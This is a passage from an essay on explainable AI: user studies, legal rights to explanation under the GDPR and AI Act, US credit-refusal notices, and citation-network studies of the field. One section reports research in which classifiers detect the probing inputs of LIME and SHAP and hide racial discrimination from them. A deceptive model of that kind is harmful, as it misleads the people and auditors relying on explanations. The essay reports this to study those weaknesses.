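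In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied people who worked with an AI about as accurate as they were, so that each had a chance to catch the other's mistakes. On three datasets, the AI's recommendations improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This could have looked like a success in a study that measured only trust or agreement.

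The results of Lim and Kulesza show that explanations sometimes help. Whether one helps depends on the task, the interface and the person, and comparing the explanation with the model does not measure any of these.

### Why machine learning took this up late

Vocabulary may explain some of the delay, since a search for "explainable" will not find a paper that only uses "intelligibility". Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, found that the two communities were relatively isolated from each other. But machine-learning researchers could learn that they should test explanations on people without reading the HCI literature, because Doshi-Velez and Kim had said so in machine-learning terms in 2017. Their paper was on the reading list that Miller's team checked.

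The difficulty of running user studies is a more likely cause. Kaur and colleagues point out that a good study requires knowledge of both the mathematics and HCI, and must be realistic without taking too much of participants' time. A researcher can calculate a faithfulness score without recruiting anyone. Where a team had both kinds of expertise, the terms caused little difficulty. Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research worked on both the apartment experiments and Kaur's study. Kaur's team credits Bellotti and Edwards as the first to consider intelligibility, and explains in a footnote that it uses "interpretability" because machine-learning researchers do.

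### Counting the papers that test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to measure how rarely explainable AI papers test their explanations on people. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic papers, for "XAI" or for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning". The search found 18,254 papers, of which 253 also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user test" or "user feedback". They discarded 16 of these as off topic, read the other 237 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

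This figure is only a minimum for how many papers run such tests, because nobody checked the other 18,001. The second search required "human" or "user" next to one of a few words that did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract describes a "user study" with 50 "participants" would not pass unless it also used one of the listed phrases. The search would have missed both Poursabzi-Sangdeh's paper and Kaur's, since neither abstract contains one. It also left out "intelligibility", so Lim's experiments would not have counted even as explainable AI. The count therefore excluded much of the community that most often tests explanations on people, partly because of the words that community uses.

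Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the rate only to 7%. The error may be larger, because Meike Nauta and colleagues found tests with users in about one in five of the 300 papers they reviewed from leading AI conferences. Suh's team has more solid evidence from the 237 papers it read. All of them used words that suggest human involvement, yet 46% had not tested their explanations on people. Some of these had only compared their output with labels that people had written earlier, and others described their method as explainable by design.

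Many of the tests were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared its explanations with one that contained grammatical mistakes. Familiarity with the criticism did not clearly make such testing more common. Eleven of the 253 papers cited Miller's literature check, and six of these had tested their explanations on people, about the same proportion as in the rest.

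Suh and colleagues also write that none of the papers in that check included empirical testing, but according to the check's appendix, four of the on-topic papers included a test on people. The mistake is easy to make because Miller's team wrote in its summary that researchers were not carrying out serious behavioural experiments.

### Explanations for developers and scientists

Many researchers can reply that their explanations are not for the public. *Interpretable Machine Learning* defines its subject as using models to extract knowledge about relationships in data. If a biologist uses a model to find a gene that affects a disease, other biologists can check the finding in a laboratory whether or not a patient could understand the model. Mechanistic researchers can make a similar argument about circuits, because activation patching gives the same result even if readers find the circuit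 diagram confusing.

Suh and colleagues accept this for scientific discovery and for work on how a system operates, though they suppose, without having counted, that such papers are a small minority. Miller and colleagues had also written that not every paper needs a behavioural experiment, and that substitute measures are reasonable for early-stage methods.

The reply works for claims about a model or about nature, but not for claims that a method helps developers. Developers are also users, and Kaur's data scientists misread tools that other specialists had built for them. A paper that says its charts help engineers find faults should test this by giving engineers the charts and some faults to find. The study can be small. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) gave a new tool to ten machine-learning practitioners and found that most could answer questions with it, but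 that they struggled with some background concepts, such as how common each class is before the model has seen any evidence. The paper concludes that even experienced practitioners need good tutorials.

### Common vocabularies for user studies

Even researchers who test explanations on people often cannot compare their results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted a model's output better when shown a formula with few inputs. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of inputs in an explanation affects how well people can tell which model is more accurate. These two studies of "interpretability" do not contradict each other, because they measured different abilities.

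Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as something that nobody can measure directly. They ask researchers to name what they varied in a study, such as the number of inputs, and what they measured, such as simulation error. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) sorted the measures used in 100 articles on user studies into six groups. Earlier reviews had grouped measures differently. One review, for example, lists "transparency" among the effects that an explanation has on users, and another lists it among the properties of a system.

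In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about an imaginary AI system that recommends drug doses or places students in courses. From the interviews, they produced a catalogue that links 12 categories of information to 60 user actions. A designer can use it to state in advance what an explanation should lead users to do, and then check whether they do it. For example, a designer might state that a list of the drugs the system considered should lead a doctor to call the pharmacist.

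Mansi and colleagues had to write new definitions before they could analyse the interviews, because the participants' terms differed so much from those of AI researchers. To the doctors and teachers, "the AI system" included the whole interface, down to the "contact us" button, and they did not treat the explanation as a separate part. The catalogue also distinguishes between *output*, *decision* and *outcome*, which a study could easily confuse. If the system recommends 30 mg of penicillin and the doctor prescribes 50 mg, the recommendation is the output, the prescription is her decision, and the patient's reduced pain is the outcome.

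The catalogue is based on 14 interviews with people in two professions, who described what they would do with a mock-up that did not respond to them. It also counts changes of mind, such as trusting the system more, as actions. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the two-input model with a visible formula than in the eight-input black box, but they followed both equally closely. Researchers who use the catalogue to compare studies will have to record whether people said they trusted a system or acted as if they did.

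## What the law means by an explanation

Courts judge an explanation by whether it lets a person exercise their rights. Faithfulness scores and most user studies don't measure this. Computer scientists took an interest in the law in 2016, when they read in a short paper that Europe was about to create a "right to explanation". The phrase spread quickly, although lawyers disagreed about whether the right existed and engineers had their own idea of what would satisfy it.

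### The wording of the GDPR

The phrase "right to explanation" does not appear in the GDPR's articles, which are its binding part. Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

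Articles 13, 14 and 15 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions, along with the decisions' significance and expected consequences. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data from elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person request the information.

The word "explanation" comes from Recital 71. Recitals are part of a law's preamble, and courts can use them to interpret the law, but they are not binding by themselves. Recital 71 says that people should have a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

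### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, argued that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. They relied mainly on Articles 13 and 14 and the safeguards in Article 22. Because the GDPR does not define an explanation, they proposed that one should at minimum show how a model's input features relate to its predictions, such as which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. Attribution methods fit this definition well. Goodman and Flaxman also warned that the law could require a complete overhaul of widely used algorithms, and pointed to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

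Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of why it made one particular decision. Legislators had considered a binding right to the second kind, but the final text mentions it only in a non-binding recital. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data, usually before it has decided anything, so the information it must provide can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and her colleagues interpreted it the same way. They concluded that the GDPR contains a limited "right to be informed".

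Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in the same year. They argued that someone who knows how a system works and what data it had about her can usually work out why it reached its decision, so the two kinds of explanation are hard to separate. This is convincing for a short scorecard but less so for a neural network, whose answer nobody could derive from a general description. Their second argument was stronger and does not depend on the recital. They said that information has to be meaningful to the person who asks for it, who is rarely a programmer, and should at least allow her to use her other rights.

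Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale also doubted that the GDPR contained a strong right to an explanation, but their main objection was that explanations are probably the wrong remedy. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to challenge an algorithm, so a right to information may give them only the illusion of protection. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they called for more attention to other measures, such as impact assessments and judicial review. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé added another term by defending a "right to legibility".

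Some of these authors disagreed partly because they meant different things by "explanation". Goodman and Flaxman wanted a description of a model's statistical behaviour, Wachter's team wanted the reasons behind a single decision, and Selbst and Powles would accept whatever information a person needed to protect herself. But they also disagreed about the law itself, and clearer definitions could not have settled how much weight a court would give to a recital.

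### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt then worked with the computer scientist Chris Russell on explanations that organisations could provide whether or not the law required them. Their law journal article, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), begins with what a person might want from an explanation: to understand the decision, contest it or find out what to change to get a better result next time. It argues that none of these aims depends on explaining the algorithm's internal logic, and proposes counterfactual explanations instead.

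Their method searches for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real application x but receives a target score y′:

minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the computer increases λ until the new score is close enough. The second term, d, measures how much the application has changed. Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding the results.

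Suppose that, for applications like the refused loan applicant's, the bank's network behaves like a points system. She scores 570 and needs 600. She loses 2 points for each percentage point of her debt ratio and 10 for each late payment. Her debt ratio is 45% and she has made three late payments, so she would have passed with a debt ratio of 30% or with no late payments. If debt ratios typically vary by 10 percentage points and late payments by 1, the change in debt ratio has a distance of 15/10 = 1.5 and the change in late payments has a distance of 3/1 = 3. The method therefore reports the debt ratio. If it didn't divide each change by the typical variation, the distances would be 15 and 3, and it would report the late payments.

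Computer scientists soon built on the proposal. In 2020, for example, Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published DiCE, which extends the formula to produce several different counterfactuals at once.

The idea had precedents outside law. Brian Lim's experiments in 2009 had included explanations of how to get a particular answer, and in 2014 David Martens and Foster Provost published a method that finds words whose removal would change how a classifier labels a document. Wachter and colleagues recognised that their search resembled the one used to make *adversarial examples*, inputs altered very slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Computer vision researchers mostly studied these as attacks, while the 2017 paper put a similar calculation to a new use, helping people challenge decisions.

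This is a good example of contact between fields producing something useful, although the paper's influence is hard to separate from that of Tim Miller, who was promoting contrastive explanations in the same year. The team had legal and technical expertise, so the method could work without computer scientists first having to find it in a law journal.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise, the agency could attribute the decision to the lender, which could reply that it had only received a number.

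In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court turned to the content of the explanation. The Austrian customer who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract had been trying for years to find out why. Dun & Bradstreet had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that a trade secret protected anything more. The information it provided also suggested that her credit was very good, even though its assessment had led the phone operator to refuse her, so its explanation seemed unfaithful in the sense used in the attention debate.

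An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not given her enough information, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the decision. She sued again, and the new court appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that would receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the law required this much.

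The Court began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies across the language versions of the GDPR. The French, Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise usefulness, the Romanian version emphasises relevance, and the Spanish and Polish versions emphasise importance. The English and German words can suggest that the information is easy to understand or that it has a certain value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and took all of them into account. It also read "logic" broadly, partly because the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". No one has the authority to combine explainability researchers' definitions in this way.

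The Court held that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Sending her a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from this duty.

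The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This describes a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

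The ruling is closest to Selbst and Powles's position because the Court based the right on Article 15 and considered what a person needs to contest a decision. The Court also used Recital 71, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had thought too weak to create a right. The ruling went against them on the right itself, but the Court's example was a kind of explanation that Wachter had helped to develop. Goodman and Flaxman were right that people could demand an explanation, but the Court did not adopt their minimum for what it must contain.

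The words "actually applied" imply that an explanation must be faithful. The Court did not say how to measure faithfulness, and researchers have proposed several tests that can give conflicting results.

### Transparency and explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses different terms again. It divides duties between *providers*, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and *deployers*, which use them. If a bank buys its credit-scoring network from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

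Article 13 protects the deployer. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A well-documented black box might therefore be transparent enough for Article 13, though Lipton would not call it transparent.

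The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is on the list, as Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) confirm in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry. The German version of the Act uses *Erläuterung* in Article 86 and *Erklärung* in the recital about it, while the English version uses "explanation" in both.

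Wendehorst and Dorffner write that Parliament added Article 86 late in the negotiations and that legislators deliberately made it broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 can cover a final decision that a loan officer makes on the basis of a network's output, whereas Article 22 refers to decisions based solely on automated processing. But the SCHUFA ruling had already extended Article 22 to many such cases, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Before the Act was adopted, a commentary published by AlgoSoc argued that the new right would add little if the GDPR already contained one, but could still be useful.

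The consumer organisation BEUC wants a demanding interpretation of the right to explanation. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says an explanation should include the specific data used and how they led to the outcome, so that consumers can recognise when their rights have been violated. Article 86 itself mentions only the system's role and the decision's "main elements".

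The two articles also start to apply on different dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products. The postponement does not cover the chapter containing Article 86, so that article has applied since 2 August 2026, when, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable.

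Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, the Act generally covers operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced its network in 2025 could therefore argue that Article 86 does not require it to give the applicant an explanation, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR too, but they were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

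### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse-action notice* that gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The sample form lists reasons such as "excessive obligations in relation to income". The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so the European argument about what counts as automated does not arise.

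The official commentary on Regulation B states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. The reasons must be accurate, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022 the responsible regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The Court of Justice took the same view of complexity in 2025.

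The commentary describes ways to choose the reasons, and they closely resemble attribution methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose these people average a 35% debt ratio and two late payments. The applicant scores (45 − 35) × 2 = 20 points below them on debt ratio and (3 − 2) × 10 = 10 points below them on late payments, so debt comes first. Another permitted method compares her with all applicants. If they average a 40% debt ratio and one late payment, she scores 10 points below them on debt and 20 below on late payments, so late payments come first.

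Explainable AI researchers would call the average a *baseline* and treat the two results as another case of attribution methods disagreeing. Regulation B allows either method. For this applicant, the choice hardly matters because a notice can list both reasons. With 50 inputs and room for only four reasons, the choice of method could determine which reasons she is given.

### Would each explanation satisfy the law?

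Suppose the bank can give the applicant an attribution score for each input, a counterfactual about her debt ratio, or a diagram of the circuit that produced the refusal. The table shows how well each would probably meet the legal requirements. A court might decide differently, especially on the AI Act, which has less case law.

| Explanation | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | US adverse-action notice |
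|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | Useful if accurate and put into plain words | May cover the main elements, but not the system's role | Enough if the bank turns them into specific, accurate reasons |
| Counterfactual | May be enough | May cover a main element, but not the system's role | Not enough if it leaves out a principal reason |
| Circuit diagram | Not enough by itself | Not enough by itself | Not enough by itself |

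The attribution scores are most useful in the United States, where the bank can translate the highest ones into "excessive obligations" and "late payments". In Europe, a list of numbers would probably not be intelligible enough. The bank would also have to be careful with LIME, because LIME's scores come from a second model and the Court requires a description of what the bank actually did. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another could therefore become a legal argument.

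The applicant learns from the counterfactual that she would have passed with a debt ratio of 30%. This explanation fits the Court's suggestion well, but she may also need to know which other data the bank used. In the United States, the explanation would be incomplete because her late payments were also a principal reason.

The circuit diagram might be the most faithful of the three, but few applicants could use it. A court-appointed expert could use it to check whether the bank's simpler explanation was true. It could also help a provider document a system's limitations for the bank under Article 13.

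None of the three shows whether a loan officer reviewed the application or simply accepted the network's answer. Article 86 requires the bank to explain this because it covers the AI system's role in the whole procedure. Most explainability methods examine only the model, so the bank would have to explain the loan officer's role itself.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

User studies usually assume that the person who designs an explanation wants to help, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds to complain. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) concludes, from both a legal and a technical perspective, that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests.

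They gave two reasons. First, an algorithm represents the world only coarsely and incompletely, which limits the reasons that can be given for its decisions. Second, even within that representation, there is no single correct explanation against which to check the company's. A company can therefore search among several explanations for one that is hard to contest, and it does not have to lie or tamper with the explanation method.

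If the bank in the loan example has miscalculated the applicant's debt ratio, the counterfactual about that ratio gives her something to dispute. The bank could instead give her the other counterfactual, that she would have passed with no late payments. This is equally true, but she can't change her past payments. The bank could justify its choice by measuring the distance to each counterfactual in raw units.

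A dishonest company could go further and design a model to produce misleading explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race, which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal. Both methods rely on testing a classifier with artificially altered inputs. The classifiers detected those inputs and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations described only the harmless rule.

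Bordt's argument is strongest where nobody outside the company can examine the model. European authorities and courts can demand information, and they could test whether changing the applicant's data has the effect the bank describes. American lenders break the law if they leave out a principal reason because another is harder to dispute. But these safeguards help only if someone uses them. The Austrian customer had to go back to court even after winning a binding judgment.

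The Court of Justice did not adopt Rudin's solution, which is to use models that people can read directly. Such a model would reduce the bank's choice of explanations but not eliminate it. Even the simple points system in this example has two true counterfactuals and two permitted ways to rank its reasons.

### How technical papers cited the law

Many computer scientists learned about the "right to explanation" from Goodman and Flaxman. Lipton cited their paper in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* when he mentioned the coming European rules, but added that it was unclear what form an explanation should take and how anyone could prove it correct. By 2019 some technical papers also reported the legal dispute. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019), a paper on cloud system design, mentions one group of Oxford researchers who thought the GDPR created the right and another who thought it fell short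 of doing so.

Citing a disputed right as settled law was a mistake, even though the Court later recognised such a right. This mistake let researchers present a new attribution method as a response to the GDPR without asking whether its explanations would help anyone contest a decision. The practical harm is harder to establish, since few practitioners name compliance as a reason for explaining their models. The claim may have done some good by drawing attention and talent to the subject.

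Computer scientists could have found the lawyers' objections by searching for a familiar phrase. The 2017 papers from Wachter's, Selbst's and Edwards's teams all have "right to explanation" or "right to an explanation" in their titles. The shared phrase may even have made the objections easier to miss, because an engineer who already knew what "explanation" meant in machine learning had little reason to look up what it meant in law.

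## What citation networks show

A few overlooked papers do not prove that two research communities are separate, so researchers can look for a wider pattern in a citation network, a graph whose nodes are papers and whose links are citations. An algorithm clusters papers that cite each other, or the same older work, unusually often. If two clusters cover similar subjects but few citations link them, the two groups of researchers may not be reading each other's work.

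Some separation is normal, because people mostly cite work on their own topic. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) inferred links between 32,559 papers from major NLP, machine-learning and computer vision conferences, using the papers' text. Papers in each field were linked to others in the same field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected, and NLP and vision were the furthest apart. The papers' actual citations showed the same pattern.

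Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026), in *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, examined a collection of articles on simulations in which many individuals each follow simple rules, a method used in ecology, epidemiology and cancer research. Within the collection, 81% of the citations in epidemiology articles went to other epidemiology articles. To find out what chance alone would produce, they randomly reassigned the subfields among articles from the same year a thousand times, and the figure was usually between 12% and 16%.

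### The 2018 map

Abdul and colleagues tried to include work that used different words. They picked 104 papers themselves and found another 261 by searching the Scopus database for eight terms, including "intelligible", "scrutable", "glass box" and "explainable". Some of these papers used the words in unrelated senses, such as "location transparency", a term from computer networking. They discarded such papers, which left 289 core papers, and then added 12,412 papers that cited those.

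The densest part of the resulting map contained recommender systems, software assistants and context-aware systems, which HCI researchers had long studied under the name "intelligibility". Newer work on interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness was developing mostly on its own and had few connections to research on *expert systems*, programs from the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules supplied by human specialists, often to medical decisions. Expert systems were the first AI systems with built-in explanations, and they had influenced the later HCI work.

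HCI also had gaps. Its clusters on interaction design were far from cognitive psychology, even though psychologists had a rich theory of explanation. Abdul and colleagues thought designers might not know this theory or might have found it hard to apply.

To check the clusters they saw on the map, they ran an algorithm that maximises *modularity*, a measure of how far a network's links stay inside its clusters. For each cluster, one takes the share of all links that lie inside it and subtracts the share expected if links ignored the clusters:

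modularity = sum over clusters of [links inside / all links − (link ends inside / all link ends)²]

Suppose a network has 100 links and two clusters, with 45 links inside each cluster and 10 between them. Each cluster has half the link ends, so it contributes 0.45 − 0.5² = 0.2, and the modularity is 0.4. A score near 0 means that links fall within clusters about as often as they would by chance. With many clusters, the maximum score approaches 1.

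The algorithm found 33 clusters with a modularity of 0.707. If all 33 were the same size, about 74% of the links would have to stay inside a cluster to give this score. Some of this apparent separation comes from how the network was built. Its links run from citing papers to core papers, and a paper that cites only one core paper will almost always land in the same cluster as that core paper. Abdul and colleagues give no score for a network of another field built the same way, so 0.707 is hard to interpret. Their more useful evidence is which clusters ended up far apart.

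### Rule extraction

One isolated cluster was *rule extraction*, which researchers developed in the 1990s and 2000s to make neural networks readable. They converted a trained network into a list of if-then rules that gave nearly the same outputs. For the bank's network, a rule might be "refuse if the debt ratio is above 40% and there are more than two late payments". Some methods derived the rules from the network's weights. Others treated the network as a black box and fitted rules to its outputs for many inputs.

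LIME, a later method, also fits a simple model to a network's answers, but only for inputs close to one case. Reading rules from weights resembles the aim of mechanistic interpretability, and Barez and colleagues now count Christian Omlin and Lee Giles's 1996 work on extracting rules from recurrent networks as part of that field's history. By the mid-1990s, rule-extraction researchers were also scoring their rules for "fidelity", meaning how often the rules and the network agreed. NLP researchers took up much the same question more than two decades later under the name "faithfulness".

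Abdul and colleagues offered three possible reasons why newer work had so little connection to older methods like these. The old techniques might be obsolete, the new researchers might be solving different problems, or they might have neglected earlier work. The citations are consistent with all three. An image classifier with thousands of pixels as inputs would need an unmanageable number of rules, which supports the idea that the old techniques are obsolete. But rule extraction would suit the bank's network well, since it has four inputs, and people were still publishing such methods, including some for deep networks, shortly before 2018.

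### Shared keywords and different citation habits

Jacovi, a co-author of the 2020 paper on faithfulness and plausibility, set out to collect the XAI literature automatically in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023). He searched titles and abstracts for 20 keywords, such as "explainability", "saliency" and "feature attribution", and required at least two matches because a single match let in too many unrelated papers. The search found 3,101 papers. He added 766 from lists that other people had compiled and 648 that he recognised among the works these papers cited most. He found another 709 by following citations and applying the two-keyword rule again. After removing 25 mistakes, he had 5,199 papers, all collected by the end of 2022.

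Jacovi concluded that the field was converging on shared keywords, which made such a search possible. But the original search missed about 27% of the papers in his collection, which he added from other people's lists and his own reading. Some of these will have used other words, or only one of the keywords. The search also missed 709 papers that did meet its rule, for technical reasons, so 27% is an upper limit on the share of the collection missed because of terminology. However, the collection doesn't include papers that used other words and appeared on nobody's list.

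Computer scientists in the collection cited its psychology papers more often than psychologists cited its computer science papers, while medical researchers cited computer scientists far more often than computer scientists cited them. Computer scientists spread their citations of philosophy fairly widely, with the ten most cited works receiving about a third, but 44.4% of their citations of law went to a single article, "Accountable Algorithms". The percentages Jacovi gives for law would fit a total of only 54 citations, very few for a literature that so often mentioned the "right to explanation".

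That total is probably too low, because the database's subject labels are unreliable. Goodman and Flaxman's paper on European law appears among the most cited works in mathematics, and a paper on gradient-based attribution appears under psychology. The broad trends may hold despite such errors, but correcting a few labels could greatly change the figures for small disciplines.

Jacovi also found that a growing share of papers had authors from at least two disciplines. This is a hopeful sign, though a computer scientist and a doctor may apply an existing method to medical data without bringing two research traditions together.

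### Areas that cite each other less than expected

Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, started from Jacovi's collection. They added every paper that cited, or was cited by, more than one paper in the collection, because many early researchers did not describe their work as XAI. The resulting network had 20,604 papers, published between 1889 and 2023, and 306,668 citations. They looked for clusters in each year's network and matched them from one year to the next, which gave 435 research areas with a median of 50 papers. Of these areas, 163 had dissolved before 2023.

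A research area can dissolve in a citation network because its work becomes widely used. One on regression models disappeared after 2010, when its papers had more links to the many other areas that used them than to each other. Rule extraction, by contrast, split from a larger area on neural networks before 2005 and was still distinct in 2020, while the rest of that larger area dissolved into various applications.

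To measure the contact between two areas, Cunningham and Greene divided the citations between them by the number of possible pairs of papers:

citation probability = citations between the areas / (papers in area A × papers in area B)

If the areas have 50 and 40 papers, there are 50 × 40 = 2,000 possible pairs. With 20 citations, the probability is 20 / 2,000 = 1%. The real rate is somewhat higher because the formula includes impossible citations, such as a 2015 paper citing one from 2020.

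A low probability is unremarkable if the areas have nothing in common. Cunningham and Greene therefore trained a regression model to predict the probability from the similarity of the areas' papers in content and the similarity of their patterns of citation with all the other areas. They measured content similarity with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text. If the regression model predicts 1.5% for the two areas in the example, that corresponds to 30 citations, ten more than there are. Cunningham and Greene called large shortfalls *knowledge gaps*. They added up the differences for each area and reported the four areas with the largest totals.

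| Research area | Some of the areas with which it had the largest gaps |
|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | Neural-network classification, variable importance, chatbots |
| Visual analytics | Adversarial examples, machine translation, comprehensibility of classifiers |
| Counterfactual explanations | Medical image segmentation, object recognition, chatbots |
| Medical image segmentation | Counterfactual explanations, contrastive explanations, clinical AI |

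Most of these gaps separate a method from a possible application, so it is not obvious that they did harm. For example, a counterfactual can tell a loan applicant what she could change, but a patient can do little with the knowledge that segmentation software would have outlined a tumour differently in a different scan. The gap between medical image segmentation and clinical AI is more worrying because both deal with medical images. The gap between visual analytics and comprehensibility could be due to differing terms, since both areas try to help people understand models, but nobody has checked which papers missed which results.

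Cunningham and Greene also looked for *knowledge silos*, the areas with the lowest total citation probability. The five most isolated were feature selection, predicting clicks on advertisements, soil and water research, COVID-19 diagnosis from medical images, and models that predict patients' outcomes. All five still had citation links with at least 62 other areas, and the COVID-19 area had links with 165.

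Two of these areas had well-documented problems. Sam Silva and Christoph Keller showed that explanations of atmospheric models can contradict what scientists know about the physical processes when the inputs are strongly correlated. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed models for detecting COVID-19 in scans and found none fit for clinical use. Cunningham and Greene see these failures as examples of the problems that isolation can cause. That may be right for the atmospheric models, since statisticians have long known that correlated inputs cause trouble. But researchers built the COVID-19 models in a hurry during the pandemic, which could explain their mistakes equally well.

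The method can miss gaps caused by differing terminology. If two areas describe the same thing in different words, SciBERT may rate their papers as less similar than they are. The regression model will then predict few citations between them, and because there are few, the method will report no gap. The prediction will be even lower if the two areas also draw on different older work. The method is best at finding areas that use similar language but rarely cite each other, which is almost the opposite of the problem people complain about when they complain about terminology.

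### What the networks leave out

All three studies began with keyword searches. Abdul and colleagues added papers by hand, and Cunningham and Greene followed citations outwards, but papers that use other terms and have few citation links to the rest are still easy to miss. Jacovi's keywords, for example, include neither "intelligibility" nor "probing". Searching for a community's name also brings in unrelated papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* left the medical database PubMed out of its counts of mechanistic papers because the results would have needed manual checking.

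The networks also contain little of the mechanistic community's early work, because the databases mainly index academic papers, not blogs and forums. A link from a forum post to an NLP paper would not count as a citation, so the data could make the two communities look further apart than they were. The data would also not show which posts ignored the NLP literature.

The most recent of the three studies used data collected in November 2023, before most of the growth in academic papers on mechanistic interpretability. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the topic grew 3.7-fold to reach 100 papers in 2025 across the three venues where it appeared. The networks therefore provide almost no evidence about whether contact improved once mechanistic researchers began publishing at conferences.

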